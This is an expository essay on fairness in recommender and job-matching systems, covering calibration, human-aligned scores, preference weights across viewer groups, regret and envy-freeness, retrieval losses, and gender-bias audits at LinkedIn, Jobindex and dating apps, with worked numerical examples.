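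LinkedIn may have compared the results for female and male viewers and found them equal. If so, the finding is correct and only the explanation is wrong. In the same audit, women's and men's shares of the viewers differed by 29 percentage points, and the team made no correction because the model used no viewer features. An audience this uneven gives a company more reason to check how well the list works for each group.

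### Viewers who know things the model does not

So far we have assumed that viewers believe the scores they see. But Dana may have heard about a film from a friend, and then she has to weigh the score against her own hunch. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibrated scores can prevent a sensible person in this position from making the best decisions.

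By sensible, or rational, they mean that someone who would watch a film with a certain score and a certain hunch would also watch it if either were higher. In the following example, the four combinations are equally common and the numbers are the shares of films that Dana would enjoy:

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low hunch | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| High hunch | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The scores are calibrated, since the columns average 0.4 and 0.6. Dana's hunches are also informative, because she enjoys 45% of the films with a low hunch and 55% of those with a high one. But when the score and her hunch are both high, she usually dislikes the film. This could happen if the model and Dana are both too impressed by famous actors, while her high hunches about low-scoring films come from a friend who knows her taste.

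With Ann and Bob's payoffs, Dana should watch the films with rates of 0.7 and 0.8 and skip the others, for an average benefit of 0.25. She would then watch a film with a score of 0.6 and a low hunch but skip one with the same score and a high hunch. If a higher score or hunch must never make her skip a film, her best rule is to watch everything except films where both are low, which gives her an average benefit of only 0.20.

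A more accurate model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that it can arise even if the score is the true probability given the model's inputs, because Dana's hunch may draw on information missing from those inputs.

They propose that scores should be *human-aligned*. If $H$ is the viewer's own confidence and $B$ is the score, perfect alignment means that

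$$P(Y=1\mid H=h,B=b)\le P(Y=1\mid H=h',B=b')$$

whenever $h\le h'$ and $b\le b'$. A film that looks at least as good to both Dana and the model must then be at least as likely to please her. Under this condition some sensible rule is also the best rule. If small violations of up to $\alpha$ remain, then with the film payoffs the best sensible rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$ compared with the best rule of all.

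Multicalibration can give a viewer scores she can follow without further thought, if the groups are defined by her hunch instead of her gender or age. The site calibrates the scores separately for films where her hunch is low and films where it is high. In the example, Dana would see scores of 0.1 and 0.8 when her hunch was low and 0.7 and 0.4 when it was high. But the site would have to ask for her hunch about each film before showing her its score, which few viewers would put up with.

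#### Evidence from quizzes and card games

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in 15,063 answers that 471 people had given with AI advice. The tasks were dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. People raised their confidence more when the AI model was more confident, whatever they had thought before, as the theory assumes. They did better with advice than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the model alone only at recognizing cities, where alignment was best. For dating paintings, the AUC was 0.727 for people alone, 0.820 for people with advice and 0.867 for the model alone. The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers advise caution.

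Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw an AI model's probability and could change their guess. The probabilities were perfectly calibrated in three groups of about 100 people, but the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, when piles had the same AI probability, those with fewer red cards tended to look redder.

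When their first guess was poor, people in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. However, the groups saw different cards, so they also differed in how misleading their own information was. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only games where people started with equally good guesses.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI scores for each level of confidence. Recalibration cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Alignment seems to matter, but recalibrating the scores has so far brought only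 a small gain.

An audit of calibration by gender can't detect misalignment. If women's hunches conflict with a model's scores more than men's do, the scores can be calibrated for both and still help women less. To test for this, an auditor would need to ask viewers for their hunches before they see the score, then compare the outcomes for women and men with the same score and hunch.

#### Learning when to trust a score

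Dana could ignore the definition of a sensible person and learn the four rates in the table. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that someone who knows how outcomes depend on her own information and the AI model's, and who uses both in the best way, is never worse off for having the advice, so any harm must come from how people use it. But few viewers know these rates. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that being unsure how good the AI's information is makes it much harder to choose a rule that uses the advice and is guaranteed to beat ignoring it.

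Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment makes the rates easier to learn. With three levels of hunch and 100 possible scores, Dana would have to learn what to do in 300 situations. If the scores are perfectly aligned, she needs only three cut-offs, one for each level of hunch. Over $T$ decisions, her total loss compared with the best rule can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{300\,T}$ without alignment, and to no more than about $\sqrt{3\,T\log T}$ with it. For 1,000 decisions, ignoring constants, the second figure is nearly four times smaller. In tests on data from the quizzes and the card game, learning cut-offs sometimes worked better than learning every situation separately, even when alignment was imperfect.

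The proofs assume that, whatever Dana decides, she finds out how the alternative would have turned out. That is realistic for an investor, who can see the prices of shares she didn't buy, but not for someone choosing films. If Dana skips every film with a low score, she will never discover that she would have enjoyed the ones her friend recommended.

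## Viewers with different preferences, and items that are never retrieved

When Dana sees only a ranking, the site decides for her how much an application is worth compared with a click. Because most sites use the same preference weights for everyone, a site can show some viewers the wrong jobs even when its scores are exactly right for every viewer.

### Two jobs and two groups of viewers

Suppose a page has room for one job and the site has two to choose from. All viewers click and apply at the rates below, and the scores equal these rates. For 80% of viewers, a click is worth 0.8 and an application 0.2, perhaps because they are only looking around. For the other 20%, a click is worth 0.2 and an application 0.8.

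| | Job P | Job Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an application | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value to the majority | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Value to the minority | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Site's total with average weights | 0.608 | 0.396 |

The last row uses the average of all viewers' weights, 0.68 for a click and 0.32 for an application. Job P ranks first, so everyone sees it, and the minority gets 0.32 instead of the 0.54 it would get from Q. No calibration test could detect this loss, because the scores are correct.

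The site's arithmetic is also correct. If everyone has to see the same job, ranking by the average weights selects the one with the highest average value. P would stay on top until the second group made up more than 59% of viewers, because switching to Q lowers the value for a majority viewer by 0.32 and raises it for a minority viewer by only 0.22.

Real sites don't know the true weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, report that employees usually set them by hand, using live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Facebook once counted every emoji reaction as five likes, and internal evidence showed that the high weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content. Hsu and colleagues warn that tuning the weights to improve overall results will tend to fit them to the majority.

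### Splitting the gap into three parts

Minority viewers can also fare worse because they work in different industries, for which the site has worse jobs or models. To separate this from the effect of preferences, Hsu and colleagues define a shared population of viewers whose features are found in both groups. If $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the shares of the two groups with features $x$, viewers with those features get weight proportional to $p_1(x)p_0(x)/(p_1(x)+p_0(x))$.

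Say half of the majority works in construction and half in retail, while half of the minority works in nursing and half in retail. The shared population then consists of retail workers. With invented utilities for the other two industries, the averages are:

| | Construction | Retail | Nursing | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.80 | 0.68 | | 0.74 |
| Minority | | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

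The total gap of 0.38 splits into $(0.74-0.68)+(0.68-0.32)+(0.32-0.36)$, or $0.06+0.36-0.04$. The first term arises because the site serves construction workers a little better than the majority's retail workers, and the last because it serves nurses a little better than the minority's retail workers. The middle term is the gap between the majority's and the minority's retail workers, who look identical to the site. Hsu and colleagues regard this term as the most intuitive sign of unfairness.

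Their Theorem 3.1 puts an upper limit on this middle part. Let $\alpha_k^*(1)$ and $\alpha_k^*(0)$ be the majority's and the minority's true weights for outcome $k$, and $\alpha_k$ the weight the site uses. For the item served, with scores $f_k$ and outcomes $Y_k$, the gap is at most

$$\sum_k\mathbb{E}\Big[|\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)|\,|Y_k-f_k|+|\alpha_k-\alpha_k^*(0)|\,f_k+|\alpha_k-\alpha_k^*(1)|\,f_k\Big],$$

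averaged over the shared population. Hsu and colleagues attribute the first term to errors in the models, which differences in preference amplify, and the other two to serving with the wrong weights.

For job P, this limit is 0.98, nearly three times the real gap. The first term contributes 0.38 even though the scores are perfect, because an outcome is always 0 or 1 and a score of 0.8 never equals it. The other two terms add up to 0.60 for any compromise between the two groups' weights, since moving towards one group's weights means moving equally far from the other's. The theorem is correct, but a site can't use it to decide which compromise to choose.

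An exact answer is available if the scores are calibrated for the items that the site serves. Two viewers with the same features see the same item and, by assumption, are equally likely to click and apply. Only the value they place on these outcomes differs, so the gap is

$$\sum_k\big(\alpha_k^*(1)-\alpha_k^*(0)\big)f_k=0.6\times0.8-0.6\times0.2=0.36.$$

The site's own weights don't appear in this formula and affect the gap only by determining which job comes first. If Q came first, the gap would be $0.6\times0.3-0.6\times0.6=-0.18$, in the minority's favour. A more accurate model wouldn't change the gap either, unless it led the site to show a different job.

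The formula requires the average of each score among the served items to match the average outcome. The maximization bias that Fan and colleagues describe can violate this condition. If it made the click scores of served jobs 0.05 too high, the formula would overstate the gap by 0.03.

A more doubtful assumption is that viewers with the same features behave alike whatever their group. Hsu and colleagues motivate their analysis by suggesting that groups may respond differently to the same job posting, but their model allows groups to differ only in what they value. If the groups applied at different rates, a single score would be wrong for both, as in the example of the two related profiles.

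### Utility gap or regret?

Even if the minority saw Q, it would get 0.54, which is 0.14 less than the majority gets from P. A better choice could undo the minority's *regret*, the difference in value between the best job for its members and the one they see. The minority's regret is $0.54-0.32=0.22$, and the majority's is zero. The gap of 0.36 is the sum of the minority's regret and the 0.14 that would remain if everyone saw their best job.

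The 0.14 may not mean anything. Suppose the minority's weights were 0.4 and 1.6, twice what the table assumes. Its members would still prefer Q to P and rank any list of jobs in the same order. But P would be worth 0.64 to them, and the gap would shrink from 0.36 to 0.04. If the weights were three times what the table assumes, the minority would seem better off than the majority, even though its members would still be seeing P instead of Q.

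Calibrated scores aren't enough to determine which version is true. They give the probability that a viewer will apply, but they don't measure whether an application is worth more to her than to another viewer. The example made the groups comparable by having each group's weights add up to 1, which was an arbitrary choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes between comparing people's levels of welfare and comparing their gains and losses. The size of a utility gap depends on both comparisons. Comparing regrets requires only a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone, and not a common zero. Averaging regret within one group also requires this common unit, because it adds up different people's losses.

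One could compare people by counting each person's best option as 1 and worst as 0. The Encyclopedia raises an objection from expensive tastes. It isn't obviously fair to treat someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, just because both have what they want most.

*Improvement* over the worst option sounds similar to regret but can give the opposite comparison between groups. Suppose the site shows P to a random half of viewers and Q to the rest. Majority viewers then gain 0.16 on average compared with always seeing their worse job, and lose 0.16 compared with always seeing their better job. For minority viewers, both figures are 0.11. The policy therefore looks better for the majority when judged by improvement and better for the minority when judged by regret.

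Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, prove that regret and improvement can both be equal across groups only if the average distance between best and worst options is the same in each group. In the example, this distance is 0.32 for the majority and 0.22 for the minority. They find the same conflict in the records of a regional homelessness service, which favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

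Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the choice of one model for several groups as a bargaining problem. Each group gets some share of its possible improvement, and they favour a rule from bargaining theory that makes the smallest share as large as possible. The table applies this and three other rules to the two jobs, using each group's worse job as its baseline. The last column repeats the calculation with the minority's weights doubled.

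| Aim | Viewers shown P | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Viewers shown P if minority's weights double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Highest utility for the worse-off group | 33% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 95% |
| Smallest regret for the group with more regret | 59% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 42% |
| Largest share of possible improvement for the group with the smaller share | 50% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 50% |

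Only the last rule never depends on the units used for a group's utility. The first rule would also switch to Q if the minority's weights were large enough. In an example from Han and colleagues, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Knowing age can improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the larger regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but makes predictions for white workers worse than if the model had ignored age. The rule based on shares gives each group 57% of its possible improvement.

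The objection about expensive tastes still applies, because the rule measures people against their own best option. The rule also needs a baseline, and the choice affects the result. If the baseline were to show no job at all, with a value of 0, the site would show P to 54% of viewers instead of 50%.

### Would anyone rather have someone else's page?

Requiring equal utility can make some people worse off without helping anyone. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*. They studied about 2,000 users from a music site and about 2,000 from a film site, using a model to estimate their unknown preferences. Compared with giving each user the best recommendations, a strong penalty for unequal utility reduced total utility by 10% for music and 5% for films.

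Do and colleagues instead propose *envy-freeness*, which requires that no user would do noticeably better with another user's recommendations. This compares two lists using one user's utility, so different users' utilities don't need to be on the same scale. Giving all users their favourite items always satisfies it. With the equality penalty, 61% of the music users would have gained more than 0.05 in utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, by swapping recommendations with another user.

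But the two-job site satisfies envy-freeness, because everyone sees P and a minority viewer would gain nothing from another person's page. Do and colleagues' experiments show the same limitation. Envy was zero when their recommender was so simple that it gave everyone the same recommendations. Envy appeared when the model was complex enough to personalize but too simple to fit everyone.

An auditor tests for envy by occasionally showing a user the recommendations meant for someone else and recording how she responds. To detect the minority's regret, the auditor would have to show Q, which nobody now sees. Do and colleagues point out that there are usually far more possible sets of recommendations than users, so searching for the best set is much harder than checking for envy.

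### Jobs that never reach the ranker

The site could calculate the minority's regret because both jobs had scores, but retrieval might have removed Q before scoring. According to Hsu and colleagues, engineers often design retrieval to find items that do well on a single outcome, such as clicks, and a separate team may manage it. If retrieval keeps only the job with the higher click rate, it keeps P and drops Q. The minority then gets 0.32 even if the site learns the minority's weights perfectly and uses them. Because the main models never score Q, an audit of scores can't detect its absence, and regret measured only among retrieved jobs is zero.

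Research on fairness to candidates describes the same risk. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that retrieval may underestimate the relevance of small businesses' items and drop them too often. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) finds that interactions between retrieval and the ranker significantly affect results, so testing each one separately isn't enough.

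Hsu and colleagues try to express the cost of poor retrieval in their Theorem 3.3. They define the quality of retrieval as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\ \text{retrieved}}\ \sum_kY_k^j\Big],$$

the expected number of good outcomes from whichever retrieved item turns out best. Suppose this is higher by more than $\varepsilon$ for the majority as a whole than for the shared population. The theorem states that, with calibrated scores and the right weights, the majority's utility must then be higher by at least $\varepsilon$ times its smallest preference weight.

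The proof doesn't establish this. It derives an upper limit on each group's utility, then subtracts the smaller limit from the larger as if they were the utilities themselves. If Ann earns at most £50,000 and Bob at most £40,000, it doesn't follow that Ann earns £10,000 more.

The result itself is also false. Suppose there is also a job R, with a click rate of 0.6 and an application rate of 0.5. Retrieval finds only R for the majority's construction workers and only P for its retail workers, who again make up the shared population.

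| | Retrieval quality | Utility with the majority's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Construction workers (job R) | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Retail workers (job P) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Majority as a whole | 1.05 | 0.63 |

Retrieval quality is 0.05 higher for the majority as a whole than for retail workers. The theorem implies that the majority's utility should be at least about 0.01 higher, but it is 0.05 lower. The quality measure weights clicks and applications equally, while these viewers care four times as much about clicks as about applications.

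The measure would fail even with only one outcome, because it picks the best item after the outcomes are known. If retrieval finds 100 jobs and a viewer independently has a 5% chance of clicking on each, there is a 99.4% chance that she would click on at least one, so the measured quality is 0.994. But the site has to choose which job to show before the outcomes are known, so her chance of clicking on that job is 0.05.

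The site can avoid both problems by measuring the expected value, with the viewer's own weights, of the best item it could choose from those retrieved. If the scores are the true probabilities given everything the site knows and the weights are right, the viewer gets exactly this value, so a gap in retrieval quality is a gap in utility. To see what viewers lose through retrieval, the site could pass a random sample of rejected items to the main models and check how often one of them would have ranked first.

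### Searching for a compromise

If retrieval returns all three jobs, the site can do better for the minority while using the same weights for everyone. If it weights both outcomes at 0.5, R totals 0.55, P 0.50 and Q 0.45, so everyone sees R. R is worth 0.58 to the majority and 0.52 to the minority. Compared with seeing P, each majority viewer loses 0.10 and each minority viewer gains 0.20, and average utility falls from 0.608 to 0.568. Without a job like R, changing the common weights could only change which group loses.

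A real site can't calculate this, because it doesn't know the true weights. It has to try different settings in live experiments, each of which takes time and gives some viewers worse recommendations. *Bayesian optimization* is a way to use fewer trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untried weights would perform and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses both to choose the next trial.

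Hsu and colleagues search for weights that do well on both average utility and equality between groups. Their method generates ten sets of weights at a time, favouring those likely to extend the set of best available trade-offs, and they try the one with the highest expected equality. The site needs to know viewers' groups to measure the results, but it uses the same weights for everyone.

For $k$ groups with average utilities $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, their equality measure is

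$$D=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\sum_{g}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\sum_h\mu_h}-\frac1k\right)^2.$$

This equals 1 when all groups have the same average, although the text below the formula in the paper gives the value as 0. Zero is correct for the original version, which doesn't subtract the sum from 1. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques developed that version at LinkedIn in *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022). Hsu and colleagues confirm in a footnote that they reversed the scale, so higher values of the printed formula are better.

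The measure is 0.87 when everyone sees P, 0.96 when everyone sees Q and 0.997 when everyone sees R. Q scores higher than P although it lowers average utility by a third, so the search needs utility as a separate goal. The measure also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Doubling the minority's weights would raise the score for P from 0.87 to 0.999 without changing what anyone sees.

Friedberg and colleagues built the measure to flag experiments that deserve a closer look, and they caution that equality between groups isn't the same as fairness because groups may want different things. Using the measure as a target is more demanding than using it to flag experiments. Regret would be a better target here, but to estimate it, the site would have to find out how well it could serve each group with weights chosen for that group alone.

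#### What the experiments found

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, clothing ratings from ModCloth, electronics ratings and one synthetic dataset. Each dataset had two outcomes and two groups, containing 80% and 20% of users. The models had nearly the same AUC in both groups, which doesn't mean they were calibrated for both. In each round, the simulated site retrieved 20 items per user and served the one with the highest total. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 rounds and compared their method with choosing weights at random and with Bayesian optimization for utility alone.

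The method gave significantly more equal results than both alternatives on all four datasets, and overall it found the best balance between equality and utility. On the electronics data, its average utility was slightly lower than with random weights. Most weights worked about equally well on that dataset, so a search could improve little, and optimizing for utility alone also did worse than choosing at random. On the clothing data, the weights that gave the most equal results were at the opposite extreme from those that gave the highest utility.

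These experiments can't show how much real groups differ in what they want, because Hsu and colleagues invented the preference differences. They also shuffled the genders in the film data to remove any differences in behaviour. In the clothing and electronics data, the two outcomes tended to occur together, so the researchers reversed one to create a conflict. For electronics, they counted a low rating as a good outcome. The results are evidence that the search works when a conflict exists. A site's operators must find out from their own viewers whether they have such a conflict.

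### Separate weights for groups or individuals

Using each group's own weights would give the minority Q and raise the minority's utility to 0.54 without lowering the majority's. Hsu and colleagues rule this out because it could count as *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of their demographic group. They describe using a single set of weights as common practice.

LinkedIn corrected scores by gender in People Also Viewed, but it could check those corrections against members' later behavior. A preference weight is harder to check. If a site gave applications a lower weight for women because women on average seemed to care less about them, it could end up showing women fewer jobs worth applying for, and would then defend this as what women prefer. Do and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which women received fewer online ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified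 men.

Group weights also fail people who differ from their group. Suppose a quarter of the minority shares the majority's preferences. The minority's average weights become 0.35 for a click and 0.65 for an application, which still put Q first. Switching the whole group from P to Q raises its average utility from 0.41 to 0.495 but lowers utility for this quarter from 0.68 to 0.36. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found similar average quality across groups in practice, but wide variation among users within each group. However, *Equity by Design?* (2026) argues that measures which treat all users as interchangeable can miss groups that a site consistently serves badly. An audit therefore needs results for both individuals and groups.

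Individual weights would avoid both stereotypes and demographic data, but the site would have to learn them. In Hsu and colleagues' model, viewers with the same features click and apply at the same rates whatever they value, so the site can't infer their weights from their clicks and applications. Dana's site could ask her whether she is browsing or looking for a new job. It could start from the common weights and adjust them as she answers more questions or reports whether earlier recommendations were useful.

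### Value that no outcome records

A site that uses the true weights for clicks and applications can still show the wrong job to viewers who also care about a company's mission, which the site can't record. Suppose a group shares the majority's weights but also values a mission they agree with at 0.5, and the chance that they agree with the mission is 0.1 for P and 0.9 for Q. To them, P is worth $0.68+0.05=0.73$ and Q is worth $0.36+0.45=0.81$. The site still shows P, and the regret calculated from its records is zero for this group.

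The site could serve this group better by using the "wrong" weights. If it raised the weight of an application from 0.2 to more than 1, Q would come first. Applications would then act as a partial proxy for the mission, because the job with the better mission also attracts more applications.

Milli and colleagues treat all recorded behaviour as evidence of how much a viewer would value an item on reflection. In their model, which has one user, two items and random prediction errors, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to how much more likely the behaviour is with the better item, divided by the variance of its predictions. If an application distinguishes good jobs from bad ones twice as well as a click does, but predictions of applications have four times the variance, an application should get half the weight of a click.

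This is another reason one set of weights may not suit everyone. Applications are rarer than clicks, and a small group gives a model fewer of them to learn from. If the model's predictions of applications are noisier for that group, the best weight for an application could be lower for its members than for other viewers, even if both groups want the same thing.

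## When the viewers and the recommended are both people

A person, unlike a film, may have an interest in being shown. When a site recommends people, or chooses which people hear about a job, a change that helps one side can leave the other worse off.

### Who hears about a job first

InstaJob tells some LinkedIn members early about new jobs, and the member it scores as a candidate is also the user who decides whether to apply. Yu and Saint-Jacques audited a version that LinkedIn never rolled out widely and has since retired. Men had better outcomes than women with the same score, so the model selected some women near the notification threshold ahead of men with higher expected outcomes.

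Yu and Saint-Jacques simulated the effect of correcting the scores. They kept the number of notifications for each job fixed and reassigned them to the members with the highest corrected scores. Men received 17% more notifications, members of unknown gender 5% more and women 22% fewer. The ratio of women's notifications to men's fell by a third (0.78/1.17 ≈ 0.67).

Total outcomes rose by less than 1%, because people near the threshold rarely both apply and attract a recruiter's attention. For the same reason, the women who lost notifications would rarely have acted on them, and they could still have found the jobs by searching.

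The audit can't show why women had worse outcomes, because the outcome depends on both the job seeker's decision and the recruiter's. In an invented example, three people are equally able, and an application counts for 1 if a recruiter notices it and 0.2 if none does.

| | Applies if notified | Recruiter notices the application | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 10% | 50% | 0.060 |
| Woman who doubts herself | 6% | 50% | 0.036 |
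| Woman whose recruiters favour men | 10% | 30% | 0.044 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only the man hears about the job, although all three scores are exactly right. If every application counted as 1, whether or not a recruiter noticed it, the third person's score would equal the man's, but the second person's would still be lower.

### Algorithmic bias and human bias

Yu and Saint-Jacques call an algorithm biased against a group if it underestimates that group's outcomes relative to another's, so they would not call either woman's score biased. Human bias is what people add through their own choices, as when a recruiter prefers men or a qualified woman decides not to apply.

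Separating the model's errors from the users' own behavior matters because the remedies differ. Correcting scores changes who gets a notification, but it doesn't make recruiters less prejudiced or job seekers more confident. To address those problems, a site could tell a job seeker that she ranks in the top 10% of applicants, or make applicants' experience more prominent than their names and photos. Those changes wouldn't correct a model that underestimates men.

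The distinction is most persuasive when nobody knows why a group applies less. If women don't want a certain job, notifying more of them annoys them and takes early notice away from men who do want it. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* adds a practical reason for keeping social remedies out of the model. Models change over time and may go unmonitored, so an adjustment built into one can have unintended effects.

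#### Do women hold back?

Yu and Saint-Jacques cite Mohr's *Why Women Don't Apply for Jobs Unless They're 100% Qualified* (2014) for the claim that women hold back more than similarly qualified men. The article discusses a popular statistic from an internal Hewlett-Packard report, that men apply when they meet 60% of the qualifications and women only when they meet all of them.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022) calls this statistic unsubstantiated and describes an online experiment with 10,468 people. Women applied when they met 56% of the requirements and men when they met 52%. The experiment found no difference among the better-qualified participants.

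Other experiments found that qualified women were much less likely to apply than qualified men. Harvard researchers advertised work on the freelancing site Upwork, asking vaguely for management expertise and experience in analytical thinking. According to the World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want*, 6% of qualified women and 22% of qualified men applied for the most expert role. When the advert stated the test scores required, 29% of the women applied. *Whether to Apply* reports similar experiments in which clearer requirements drew more qualified women but had mixed effects on men. The size of the problem seems to depend on the job and the advert, so a site has to measure it on its own listings.

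"Self-doubt" may also be the wrong name for it. Mohr concluded that people who held back had misjudged the hiring process, not themselves. Coffman's *When to Apply?* found that in fields associated with men, women underrated their chances partly because they thought employers' standards were higher than men thought they were. Someone who is wrong about the standard needs information about it, which a corrected score doesn't provide.

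#### The remedy has to reach her

The Upwork result suggests that a clearer advert can help in cases where correcting the score can't, which fits Yu and Saint-Jacques's view that human bias should be addressed by changing the product. If clearer wording led the woman in the second row to apply 10% of the time, her expected outcome would rise to 0.06, and a retrained model could give her the same score as the man.

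But she has to see the advert first. While her score is below the threshold, she gets no notification, so neither the clearer wording nor a message about being in the top 10% is likely to reach her. The model also gets no new data about women like her. Calibrated scores can therefore keep product changes from reaching the group they were supposed to help. To avoid this, the site could notify a small random sample of people below the threshold and check whether their behaviour has changed.

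The simulation also fixed the number of notifications, so men could gain only if women lost. LinkedIn could have notified the men it had overlooked and kept notifying the women, though people would then ignore more notifications and each recipient would get a smaller head start. Still, a gain of less than 1% in total outcomes is a weak reason to withdraw more than a fifth of women's notifications before finding out why women apply less.

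### What a job is worth to the applicant

InstaJob's outcome also leaves out how much the applicant would benefit. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, studied this with the French public employment service. In their model, a job seeker applies when she expects to gain from it, so a high probability of applying is evidence that the job would be worth a lot to her. If $p_a$ is the probability that she applies and $p$ is her chance of being hired if she does, the value of showing her the job is proportional to

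$$-p\,\log(1-p_a).$$

Suppose a job seeker has a 10% chance of applying for job A and a 10% chance of getting it if she applies. For job B, the chances are 5% and 30%. Ranking by predicted applications puts A first, but B is worth more to her (0.0154 versus 0.0105).

In two randomized experiments, Bied and colleagues compared several ways of ranking vacancies. A ranking that approximated this formula clearly beat the service's two existing systems, one based on stated preferences and the other on predicted hires. Ranking by predicted applications did nearly as well, so the gain from serving job seekers rather than predicting their behaviour was modest.

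The formula assumes that she knows her chance of being hired. If she overestimates the bar for job B and applies only 2% of the time, B's value drops to 0.0061 and A moves to the top. Her false belief has the same effect on the ranking as a lack of interest, and she becomes less likely to see the better job. So if women misjudge the bar more often than men, even a ranking meant to maximize job seekers' welfare can serve women worse.

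### When a score reproduces other people's choices

Recruiters who look for candidates are viewers too, and their past choices can shape what a model later recommends. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. A model gives the portal's recruiters a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy, and they may use it or skip it and search themselves.

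Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.64 for the model's full lists and 0.70 when each list was cut to the number of people the recruiters contacted. For the recruiters' own contacts, it was 0.81 when they ignored the list and 0.85 when they looked at it first. It was highest, at 0.88, for their own searches after seeing the list. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly by how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies.

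The portal no longer shows names or photos to recruiters in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from the period when it did show them. If so, the model kept reproducing human bias after the company had removed a source of that bias.

That explanation is unproven, because the ratios compare women and men among all available CVs without adjusting for who suits which vacancy. They could partly reflect the mix of jobs. Jobindex records whether the people it contacts respond positively. Comparing the responses of women and men with the same score would show whether the model underestimates women.

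Dating apps raise the same problem without an employer. If users like dark-skinned people's profiles less often, an app that ranks by accurate predictions of likes will show those profiles less often. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights agreed that the dating app Breeze had reason to suspect its algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users, and decided that Breeze must prevent this (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

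The same institute ruled on Facebook's job adverts in February 2025. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute found the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women "typically female professions", and said Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. That October, France's rights watchdog called the system indirect discrimination, a ruling that Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Both bodies looked at who sees which jobs, so showing that the predictions were accurate would not have been enough to answer the complaint.

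It can also be hard to separate the effects of users' behaviour from those of the algorithm. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (2026) simulates users who make first contact more or less often depending on the contacts they have had. A small initial difference between men and women grew through feedback, even when both followed the same rule. The growth also depended on which users could meet, and was strongest when each user had a few randomly chosen possible contacts and weaker when a few popular users had very many. An auditor who recorded the final difference as a fact about men and women would miss the part that came from the app's design.

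### The price of exposure

Even an unbiased ranking can leave some candidates almost invisible because others always score slightly higher. A site can guarantee everyone some exposure, but viewers will then see some people who suit them less. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) analyse how much worse this makes viewers' recommendations.

In their model, each viewer sees one candidate, and a match is worth the same to both. Viewer $i$'s utility $U_i$ is a share of what she would get from her best match. Candidate $j$'s utility $I_j$ is a share of what he would get if the site showed him to everyone. The site chooses the probabilities $\rho$ of showing each candidate to each viewer, and solves

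$$\max_\rho\,\min_i U_i(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_j I_j(\rho)\ge\gamma\, I^*_{\min},$$

where $I^*_{\min}$ is the most that it could guarantee to every candidate at once. When $\gamma$ is 0, all viewers see their favourite. When $\gamma$ is 1, the guarantee to candidates is as strong as possible.

Suppose half of the recruiters on a site value Priya at 0.9 and Omar at 0.1, and the other half value them the other way round. Showing each recruiter her favourite is also best for the candidates, so the guarantee does not lower recruiters' average value. If every recruiter values Priya at 0.9 and Omar at 0.1, the full guarantee means showing each candidate half of the time, and recruiters' average value falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

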